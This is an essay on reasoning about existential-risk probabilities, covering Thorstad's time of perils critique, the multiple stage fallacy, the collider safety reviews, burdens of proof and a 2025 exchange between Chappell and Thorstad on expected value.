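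How far risk has to fall depends on how long humanity is supposed to last. If a risk of 10 to 20 percent per century falls by four or five orders of magnitude, it ends up between about 1 in 50,000 and 1 in a million. That would give humanity a good chance of lasting a million years, but not a billion. For an even chance of lasting a billion years, a 20 percent risk would have to fall by a factor of about three million. The hypothesis could therefore be right about the next million years even if a catastrophe within a billion years is almost certain.

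If existential risk today is lower than estimated, long-term survival would be easier to reach. A risk of 0.1 percent this century, for example, would need to fall only 1,000-fold to reach one in a million. Long-term survival is therefore more probable than the time of perils hypothesis, which also requires the present to be unusually dangerous.

### Disasters, centuries and premises

The claim that a catastrophe will happen is a disjunction, a statement that is true if any of its parts is true, because one risk is enough to cause a catastrophe. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2006), a writer on AI risk, applies this to human extinction in the next century, which could come from any known danger or from one that nobody foresaw. He also describes research by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showing that people tend to underestimate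 the probability of disjunctions and overestimate that of conjunctions. For example, people underestimate the chance that at least one of seven events will happen when each has a 10 percent probability. That chance is 52 percent if the events are independent.

Survival is a conjunction because humanity has to get through every century. The chance of avoiding all seven of those events is 48 percent, so the chance that at least one happens is 52 percent.

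The case for either prediction is also a conjunction, but of premises about the world rather than of disasters or centuries. To show that catastrophe is likely, a pessimist needs premises about how large the risks are and how long they last. Pointing out that a single disaster would be enough doesn't show this, since ten independent dangers that each have a one in a million chance of ending humanity have a combined chance of only about one in 100,000. Confusing the two kinds of conjunction can make the pessimistic case look stronger than it is, because catastrophe needs only one thing to go wrong and so seems to require fewer assumptions.

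Someone who expects humanity to last a billion years can cover nearly all of those ten million centuries with a single premise, rather than a separate assumption for each. If humanity enters a state with an existential risk of one in a billion per century, it has a 99 percent chance of surviving ten million centuries.

A single danger can also depend on several conditions. Ord's 10 percent estimate for AI is a 50 percent chance that AI more intelligent than humans arrives within a century, multiplied by a 20 percent chance that humanity then fails to stay in charge. The AI risk is therefore a conjunction, even though it is one item in a disjunction of dangers.

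### Futures that fit neither prediction

Showing that one prediction is improbable doesn't make the other probable. If the persistent-risk claim has a 33 percent chance of being true and the time of perils hypothesis has 10 percent, other futures have the remaining 57 percent. The table gives four examples.

| Future | Why it isn't a time of perils | Why it doesn't fit the persistent-risk claim |
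|---|---|---|
| Today's main dangers turn out to be minor, and so do later ones | Risk isn't high now | No new technology can end civilisation |
| Risk starts at 10 percent per century and falls by a fifth each century | A 10,000-fold fall takes over 4,000 years | The risks shrink fast enough for a 60 percent chance of lasting survival |
| Risk soon becomes negligible, except for three later crises with a 5 percent risk each | Safety has exceptions | The later crises leave an 86 percent chance of survival |
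| Invention runs out within a few centuries, but old weapons leave a constant 0.1 percent risk per century | Risk doesn't fall far enough | No dangerous technologies remain to be found |

The last future would end almost as badly as the persistent-risk claim predicts. Humanity would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a million years after invention ended, though the cause would be a failure to control old dangers. The middle two futures would be fairly hopeful, even though each contradicts Thorstad's list. So anyone who rejects one of these predictions should say which part they think is false, because doubting that risk is high now is a reason for optimism, while doubting that it can stay low is a reason for pessimism.

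### When premises share a cause

The garden party shows that separate probabilities give the wrong answer when one event makes another more likely. This matters especially for the last three of Thorstad's parts, because one development might make all of them true. For example, a worldwide institution kept stable by AI could reduce risk soon and by a great deal, and keep it low.

Suppose a common cause of this kind has a 20 percent chance of appearing, and that none of the three parts can hold without it. If it does appear, each part has a 95 percent chance of holding, independently of the others. The chance that all three hold is

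0.2 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 17 percent

Taken separately, each part has a probability of 0.2 × 0.95, or 19 percent. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.19^3, or about 0.7 percent, which is 25 times too low because it triple-counts the doubt about whether the institution will exist. Assuming that risk falls soon also means assuming that the institution exists, so the chance that the fall is large rises from 19 to 95 percent.

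The common cause has to support all three parts. Distance between star systems might make a civilisation much safer, but *High risk, low reward* notes that this protection won't come for many millennia, so it can't explain a fall in risk within a few centuries. If the parts instead depend on separate causes, with better government reducing risk soon, space settlement reducing it further and AI making the reduction permanent, then three developments have to succeed and the probability may be much closer to the low figure.

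Shulman's reasons for expecting safety have a similar structure. Most of the seven deal with only one kind of danger, so they are not alternative routes to a safe future. Cheap protection against germs, for instance, would not stop a hostile AI system. A civilisation that relied on these narrower protections would need many of them to work at once, whereas trustworthy AI or permanently stable policies might each cover most dangers alone.

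A shared cause can also make a conjunction less probable than simple multiplication suggests. Suppose the world is equally likely to be one where attack is easier than defence and one where defence is easier:

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is high today | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Risk later falls to a very low level for good | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| Both, if independent within each world | 4.5% | 3.5% | 4% |

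Multiplying the averages in the first two rows gives 10 percent, but the correct answer is 4 percent, because the same facts that make today dangerous also make a safe future less likely. This is a more precise form of Thorstad's argument that the reasons for thinking risk is high now also count against expecting it to fall.

However, AI could make the two premises more likely to be true together. It accounts for more than half of Ord's estimate of today's risk, and it is also the most discussed route to lasting safety. Learning that very powerful AI will arrive this century could therefore raise both the probability that the present is dangerous and the probability that the danger will soon end. It isn't clear whether this effect is larger than the opposite one, so treating the premises as independent may not be a neutral starting point.

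Common causes also make the persistent-risk claim more likely than multiplying its parts' separate probabilities would suggest. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that governments never learn to cooperate. Suppose also that the claim's last three parts each have a 95 percent chance of holding if governments don't cooperate, and no chance if they do. If the first two parts each have an 80 percent chance regardless of how governments behave, the whole claim has a probability of 33 percent. Multiplying the five separate probabilities would give only 12 percent.

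### The multiple stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks people should avoid arguments that multiply a long list of stages. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, explains the objection with a forecast about Donald Trump. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass, from an early free-for-all to the party convention, and gave him at most a 50 percent chance at each. Six 50 percent chances multiply to about 1.6 percent.

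By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75 percent. Arbital accepts that the nomination alone doesn't prove 2 percent was a bad forecast, since unlikely things sometimes happen. The gap between 25 and 75 percent is better evidence, because a candidate who has already passed four stages is probably stronger than expected, and Silver's probabilities for the later stages don't seem to have allowed for that. The comparison isn't perfect, because by March traders also knew how Trump had passed the earlier stages.

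Arbital describes several ways this method can go wrong. People find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds if the early stages succeeded. They also forget that there may be other routes to the same result. For example, Trump won enough delegates to avoid a contested convention, so Silver's last stage never had to happen. People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities, so a long list of stages produces a low answer whatever the claim. Someone who never goes above 80 percent for a single stage can't go above 11 percent for a claim with ten stages. If the claim's true probability were 90 percent, the stages would have to average about 99 percent.

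A sceptic who wants a low answer also has a reason to keep adding stages. The last three parts of Thorstad's list could be combined into the single premise that humanity will soon reach a lasting safe state. Someone who gives this premise a probability of 20 percent might give each of the three parts 50 percent when asked about them separately, which multiplies to 12.5 percent. Both figures are for the same claim, so at least one must be wrong.

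Splitting the persistent-risk claim can create a different error. The claim doesn't require every defence to fail, because repeated failure against one kind of danger could be enough. If a critic divided the failure of defences into failures against pathogens, AI and weapons nobody has imagined, then multiplied their probabilities, they would be treating alternatives as stages that must all occur.

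Yudkowsky's claim that the whole method is doomed seems too strong, because the multiplication rule is a theorem and some claims do have many independent requirements. Refusing to list premises would also make it harder to notice an improbable one. The errors Arbital describes are reasons to check whether each stage is necessary, and to estimate its probability assuming the earlier stages have already happened.

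### Stories and lists that seem too plausible

People make the opposite mistake when they accept a detailed story because each step sounds plausible. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman told 88 students about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination. When asked to rank statements about her by probability, 89 percent ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". The first cannot be more probable than the second, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

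Professional forecasters made the same error. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that this would happen and the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities, presumably because an invasion would explain the break in relations.

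Yudkowsky warns that detailed reassurances can create a false sense of safety. In one example, a United Nations commission develops nanotechnology first and stops it spreading until the commission has built a shield that protects everyone indefinitely. Each added step makes the story less probable but more convincing, because it gives a reason for the next step. Many accounts of a lasting safe state have this form. It is always more probable that something will make humanity safe than that a particular treaty, enforced by a particular kind of AI, will do so.

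Stories of doom have the same weakness. A scenario in which a laboratory invents a new weapon, a treaty collapses and a small group uses the weapon is less probable than the general claim that some new weapon will end civilisation. The detail helps show how a catastrophe could happen, but it should make people more confident that one will happen only if they had doubted it was possible.

A long list of possible disasters can mislead even when none of the entries is detailed. In *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, the pseudonymous blogger TFD points out that slightly overestimating the probability of each of many alternatives can make an unlikely event seem almost certain. TFD adds that people rarely write down the numbers and may just say that the case is disjunctive, which hides the overestimate.

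For example, suppose each of fifty future technologies has a 0.1 percent chance of ending civilisation, but someone guesses 2 percent for each. If the technologies are independent, the chance that at least one ends civilisation is about 5 percent, but the guess puts it at about 64 percent. Stone's list of galactic dangers was similarly sensitive to the guess for each entry.

Common causes also affect the total risk. An average risk of 2 percent per technology could mean that there is a 90 percent chance that defence always wins and none of the fifty technologies is dangerous, and a 10 percent chance that each carries a 20 percent risk. The total risk would then be about 10 percent, instead of the 64 percent it would be if the risks were independent.

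## Who bears the burden of proof over possible risks

Nobody can measure the probability that some future invention will be dangerous, or that humanity will one day be safe, so writers on both sides tend to argue that the burden of proof falls on their opponents. How much proof they can fairly demand depends partly on the kind of danger, because some dangers leave far more evidence than others.

Asteroid impacts and nuclear war are plainly possible, since asteroids have hit Earth and nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities. Nobody needs to argue that the danger is real. Researchers can study how often such events have happened, how close the near misses came and how many weapons exist, though they still disagree widely about the probabilities.

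Other suspected dangers may be physically impossible. Strange matter may not exist, and *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that people may never manage to build superintelligent AI. Evidence about such dangers has to come from theory, similar events in nature or progress towards the technology. This doubt limits the risk from each danger, but the combined risk can still be high. Suppose there are ten independent dangers, each with a 30 percent chance of being possible, and that any possible one is certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. The chance of a catastrophe is then 97 percent. The reply that a suspected danger may not exist is therefore much weaker against a prediction based on many dangers than against one based on a single danger.

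Evidence is scarcest for dangers nobody has identified, because there is no known mechanism to study. The best evidence is how often people have been surprised before. Most of Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk over the next century comes from AI and engineered pandemics, which hardly anyone discussed in 1900. If Ord's estimates are roughly right, a list of dangers written then would have missed most of today's risk, and today's list is probably incomplete too.

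That is a reason to expect some unknown dangers, but not to believe in any particular invented one. *Comparison of cosmic ray flux at sqrt(s) > 14 TeV with LHC luminosity* (2008) invents "LHConium", a harmful substance that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would produce only under conditions that cosmic rays have never tested. By definition, cosmic rays can't provide evidence against LHConium, but nothing supports it either, and the paper calls its probability extremely small.

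### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Once someone proposes a mechanism, others can check it. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might make hydrogen in air and water fuse into helium, according to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023). If the energy from each reaction started more reactions, fusion could spread through the atmosphere.

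Hans Bethe, another physicist on the bomb project, dismissed the idea immediately. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly thought work should stop if there was even the slightest chance of it happening. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the remark that it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

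A reaction spreads only if it heats the surrounding air faster than the energy escapes, so the physicists could settle the question by comparing the two rates. In a 1946 report, three of the project's scientists calculated that the air would always lose more energy as radiation than it gained from the reactions, whatever its temperature. They were worried that the safety factor, the ratio of energy lost to energy gained, fell to about 1.6 at extremely high temperatures. But reaching those temperatures would have taken far larger bombs than anyone was planning, and even then a further loss of energy would have stopped the reaction.

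A plausible mechanism and an enormous possible loss were enough for others to take atmospheric ignition seriously, without Teller having to show that it was likely. Those who wanted to continue the project then had to show why it wouldn't happen. They could do this without any record of past explosions because they knew which reactions to examine. Nobody could have done a similar calculation for a danger with no proposed mechanism.

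The written proof was less complete than people sometimes assume. The report appeared a year after the first test. Its summary says only that a chain reaction is not "likely" to start, then calls one impossible for much larger bombs. The report also recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

### The collider safety reviews

Physicists had better evidence when people worried that the LHC might destroy Earth, because cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) estimated that more than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision have hit Earth since it formed. That equals about 100,000 runs of the LHC's whole planned programme. The Sun, which is much larger, has received the equivalent of about a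 billion programmes.

But the two kinds of collision differ in one important way. When a cosmic ray hits a planet, any new particle keeps moving fast and might pass straight through. When two beams collide head-on in the LHC, a new particle could be slow enough to stay on Earth. This matters most for microscopic black holes, which some theories with extra dimensions of space allow. Ellis and colleagues gave three arguments that these would be harmless:

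1. They should evaporate almost instantly, as Stephen Hawking predicted, although no experiment has directly observed this.
2. If they didn't evaporate, most would have an electric charge. Earth and the Sun would have stopped the charged ones that cosmic rays made, and both have survived.
3. If they were stable and had no charge, they would still get stuck in very dense stars. Any that grew fast enough to threaten Earth would have had visible effects on those stars.

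A catastrophe would require all three arguments to fail. If each independently had a 1 percent chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. The arguments aren't fully independent, but the connection between them makes joint failure less likely. A black hole would lose its charge by a process much like the one that should make it evaporate, so if the physics behind evaporation is wrong, black holes would probably keep their charge and the second argument would still apply.

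*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of attempts to stop the LHC in court, is more suspicious of the safety reviews. The 2003 review relied on the argument that black holes would evaporate, while the 2008 review relied mainly on evidence from cosmic rays, yet both concluded that the LHC was safe. The 2008 review also said that black holes presented "no conceivable danger", a stronger claim than the technical paper behind it made.

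The reviewers might well have changed their argument in this way if they had settled on the conclusion in advance. But a true conclusion can also have several good arguments for it, and the 2008 review kept evaporation as its first argument. The criticism of the wording is stronger, because people had thought of the danger and the review's task was to assess it.

### How far to trust a tiny estimate

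Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg make a more general criticism in *Probing the Improbable*. A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report estimates the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. If it does, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

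Serious flaws are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.1 to 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also examine a safety analysis for an earlier collider, which put the risk from strange matter below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3 percent chance of at least one error.

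That analysis did ignore the fact that only survivors can examine the record, a flaw Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out when the collider had been running for five years. But their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original. A flaw in an argument for safety is a reason to be less confident, but it does not necessarily mean that the danger is real.

Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC reviewers, once spoke of probabilities below 10^(−40), according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Such a figure may follow from established physics, but nobody can be that sure of having applied the physics correctly.

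The hardest number to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. In one of Ord and colleagues' examples, society accepts at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of destroying Earth must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw must be below 0.15 percent. They thought it would be too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantial argument. The assumption has some support, though, since a mistake in the review wouldn't by itself make black holes stable, uncharged and fast-growing.

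Ord and colleagues respond to the objection that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply the method to their own argument. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the estimate rises to about one in 10 million.

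The formula affects both predictions about the long-term future. Suppose someone thinks humanity will reach a state with a one-in-a-billion risk of catastrophe per century, but allows a 1 percent chance that this reasoning is mistaken, in which case catastrophe is certain. Humanity's chance of lasting a billion years after reaching that state falls only from 99 to 98 percent, because the same mistake would apply to every century and so the 1 percent counts only once.

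An extremely low estimate of the chance of lasting safety can rise greatly once we allow for errors in the argument behind it. Suppose an argument puts the chance at 10^(−15). If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and lasting safety has a 1 percent chance in that case, the estimate rises to about one in 100,000. Many strange possibilities still aren't worth considering, because they would remain extremely improbable even if a particular argument against them failed.

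### Proof for action and proof for belief

The burden of proof can concern how sure people must be before they act or how probable a claim is. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) is mainly about action. An emergency room admits many patients who turn out to be healthy, because sending home one person with a heart attack is much worse. A criminal court requires strong evidence and lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price concludes that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it must be before people can ignore it. For a threat to the whole species, Price suggests a crude upper limit on that probability, the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, which is about one in 10 million flights.

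This is a good rule for deciding what to investigate, but it isn't evidence that a catastrophe is likely. A doctor who admits a patient with a 2 percent chance of a heart attack still thinks there is a 98 percent chance that the patient won't have one. A small chance of unknown dangers may justify spending money to look for them, but it doesn't support the prediction that they will eventually end civilisation. Price also advises listening to experts, which is difficult when nobody has identified the danger. Overestimating danger can do harm too, since people who wrongly believed that it would never end might accept permanent surveillance.

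For belief, the equivalent of a burden of proof is a low prior probability, meaning the probability someone gives a claim before considering the evidence in question. The rule for updating it is

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

where the strength is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the evidence for lasting safety has a strength of 10. Someone who starts at 10 percent should rise to about 53 percent, while someone who starts at one in 100,000 should rise only to about one in 10,000. They agree completely about the evidence, so telling either of them to meet the burden of proof won't resolve the disagreement. They need to discuss why they started where they did.

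A court can settle a case without enough evidence by ruling against the side with the burden of proof, but assigning that burden doesn't determine how likely a claim is. If the argument for lasting safety fails, the probability of lasting safety returns to its prior rather than falling to zero, and the same is true of the claim that risks will persist.

### What each side says the other owes

*Extinction risk and longtermism* places a burden of proof on people who predict catastrophe. They can't assume that a suspected danger recurs every century if it may not exist or may come only once. The post also quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that either a very high or a very low probability of surviving a billion years would seem overconfident. His warning is reasonable, but it is also a claim about the right starting point and needs as much support as the alternatives.

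Thorstad argues that people who blame new technology for a high risk today must give a reason to expect the risk to fall, since later technology will be even more powerful. In *High risk, low reward*, he deliberately argues from his opponents' own assumptions.

Someone who predicts an endless series of unknown dangers needs to support that prediction with an argument, and so does someone who expects today's high risk to disappear.

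The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell and the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argue that even a small chance of lasting safety makes preventing extinction enormously valuable, so critics need to show that the chance is vanishingly small. This could be right even if catastrophe is almost certain, because the argument is about the expected value of survival, which is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability.

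### The exchange between Chappell and Thorstad

In October 2025, Chappell argued in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high, even if the other 99 percent goes to a model in which little is at stake. He relied partly on the point from *Probing the Improbable* that an argument for a tiny probability may itself be flawed. He also criticised Thorstad for treating doubts about the time of perils hypothesis as enough to undermine the case for reducing existential risk.

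In Thorstad's own model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century if risk stays at 20 percent per century, but about 16,000 centuries if risk falls to one in a million per century after two dangerous centuries. Someone who gives the second future only a 1 percent chance should therefore value the cut at about 160 centuries. The second future contributes most of that value unless its probability is below about one in 160,000.

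Chappell conceded that a possible risk could be canceled out by another possibility with equally high stakes in the opposite direction. Chappell also accepted that people may give a claim a vanishingly low probability if they sincerely think it deserves one, and would dismiss a stranger who promised astronomical rewards in return for money on that basis.

A commenter on *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* argued that the charge of overconfidence can apply to both sides. Suppose one person gives the time of perils hypothesis a 10 percent chance and another gives it 10^(−20). The second person sounds wildly overconfident, but the first must also believe that extinction in some later century is extremely improbable if humanity survives until then, which can sound just as overconfident.

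The reader later withdrew the objection. If the risk in century N is only about 1/N, the expected value of the future can still be infinite, and 1/N isn't implausibly low for a civilisation that has survived N centuries. The mathematics is right, but less helpful than it seems. With a risk of 1/(i + 2) in century i, humanity's expected survival over the next billion years is only about 30 centuries. The infinite total comes from times vastly further in the future. The expected value within a billion years is enormous only if later centuries are worth much more than this one. If century i were worth i times as much as this one, the total over that period would be about 20 million present centuries.

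*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) added a numerical version of the argument in early December. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a state of almost no risk is possible, and a 10 percent chance that humanity, having avoided one catastrophe, would reach it before another. Preventing the catastrophe is then 100 times less valuable than if safety were guaranteed. But if there is a 0.01 percent chance that the future could contain 10^52 happy people, cutting the risk of extinction by one in 10^20 saves 10^28 lives in expectation, which is still 10^26 after dividing by 100.

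Bentham's Bulldog expects critics to answer that larger futures are proportionally less likely, and replies that if there is any real uncertainty about this, the large futures dominate again. One commenter objected that in ordinary life, larger promised rewards usually do have lower expected payoffs. Another pointed out that the argument now needs extra assumptions, especially that some technology could remove nearly all other risks, and that people who don't believe in superintelligence may reject it.

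Thorstad replied in late December that both writers were assigning substantial probabilities to strong claims without offering new evidence. He compared this to Pascal's wager, which says that even a small chance of an infinite reward is a reason to believe in God. The classic "many gods" objection is that one can just as easily imagine a god who punishes believers. Thorstad calls this the naming game, because anyone can keep naming improbable possibilities with enormous stakes. His example is a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future has to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would readily give that a probability below 10^(−100).

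Thorstad argues that such low probabilities are common. The probabilities of incompatible futures can't add up to more than 100 percent, so most detailed claims about the distant future must be very improbable. This is true, but it doesn't show which claims are improbable. A thousand incompatible futures have an average probability of at most 0.1 percent, but one of them could still have a probability of 50 percent.

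Thorstad also warned against repeatedly accepting a discount on expected value to keep a doubtful assumption. Someone might do this once for lasting safety, again for an enormous population and again for a disputed ethical theory. If each discount divides the expected value by 100, twelve of them reduce 10^30 expected lives to a million, before allowing for how little any one action can change the risk. He conceded that the argument might work once, depending on the numbers.

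Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread the post, which explained how uncertainty affects expected value. It used the 1 percent only as an illustration, not to persuade anyone who thinks the true probability is negligible. Chappell also objected to Thorstad's view of the burden of proof, arguing that neither side can assume its own prior is correct until the other argues extensively against it. Chappell finds Shulman's case for lasting safety reasonably plausible, and far more credible than the time of carols.

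Thorstad answered that academic readers already know that uncertainty matters. He had called the arguments for the time of perils hypothesis "inconclusive" so that readers could decide how much probability they deserved, and had left out his own probability because the paper didn't give adequate grounds for one. According to him, most of his academic readers find the claims he criticises even less plausible than he does, though their opinion isn't an argument about existential risk.

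By the end, Chappell and Thorstad hardly disagreed about the arithmetic. Chappell is right that a hypothesis can have a large expected value even if it is inconclusive or probably false, though Thorstad is also right that high stakes are no evidence for it. Thorstad's point matters more for judging whether humanity will survive, because Chappell's argument would work even if humanity had a 99 percent chance of dying out early.

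Another commenter argued that the time of carols is a poor comparison because it is far more specific, whereas risk could fall in many ways. People also want to avoid disasters and will probably keep trying, while hardly anyone wants endless carols. The desire to avoid disasters is some evidence that safety would last, though past wars happened even when people wanted to avoid them.

Another commenter worried that people guess the probabilities of models without considering how extreme the models are. Suppose children guess how gravity weakens with distance. If 60 percent choose the correct exponent of −2, 20 percent choose −20 and 20 percent choose −200, the average is an absurd −45.2. The 20 percent weight on −200 reflects the children's ignorance, not evidence. A 1 percent chance of an astronomically large future could be the same sort of guess. The example doesn't show that it is, because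 nobody has measured the chance of lasting safety the way physicists have measured gravity.

### Four possible histories of risk

In an earlier forum discussion of Thorstad's paper, one commenter compared four histories and argued that none of them is the natural default.

| History | Before modern technology | Now | Later | The commenter's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always low | Low | Low | Low | Requires rejecting the evidence that risk is high now |
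| Always high | High | High | High | Makes humanity's long survival extraordinarily lucky |
| Risen for good | Low | High | High | A serious possibility |
| Risen and then fallen | Low | High | Low | Also a serious possibility |

Thorstad's paper is about people who already think risk is high, so it sets aside the possibility that risk has always been low. Humanity's survival is strong evidence that risk has not always been high either. The remaining possibilities are that risk rose permanently or that it rose temporarily. Both involve the same surprising rise, so the commenter saw no reason to think a permanent one much more likely. The commenter would therefore want strong arguments before giving a later fall less than a 10 percent chance, let alone less than one in 100,000.

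The commenter also asked whether someone who woke from cryogenic sleep in the 41st century, knowing nothing about the new world, would expect it to be as dangerous as the 21st century. Many people would say no, but another participant pointed out that the scenario assumes humanity has survived, which people today can't take for granted.

The same participant replied that Thorstad doubts only one part of the "risen and then fallen" history, that risk will fall soon and to a very low level. Several simple patterns also favour a permanent rise. If large changes are rare, the present level will probably last. A steady upward trend would make later risk higher still, and regular cycles would keep bringing the danger back. The first commenter accepted some of this and allowed that priors alone might justify odds between 10 to 1 and 1,000 to 1 against a lasting fall, but not much more.

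Neither participant thought counting patterns could settle the matter, because the answer depends on technology. The count also depends on how the possibilities are divided. If "risen for good" and "risen and then fallen" get equal shares, a fall has a 50 percent chance. If "risen for good" is split into steady risk, rising risk and recurring peaks, and all four possibilities get equal shares, the chance of a fall drops to 25 percent. Splitting the falls into fast and slow ones, with equal shares for all five, raises it to 40 percent. A person who claims that one history is the default has usually chosen one of these divisions without defending it, and that choice can matter more than the evidence they then present.
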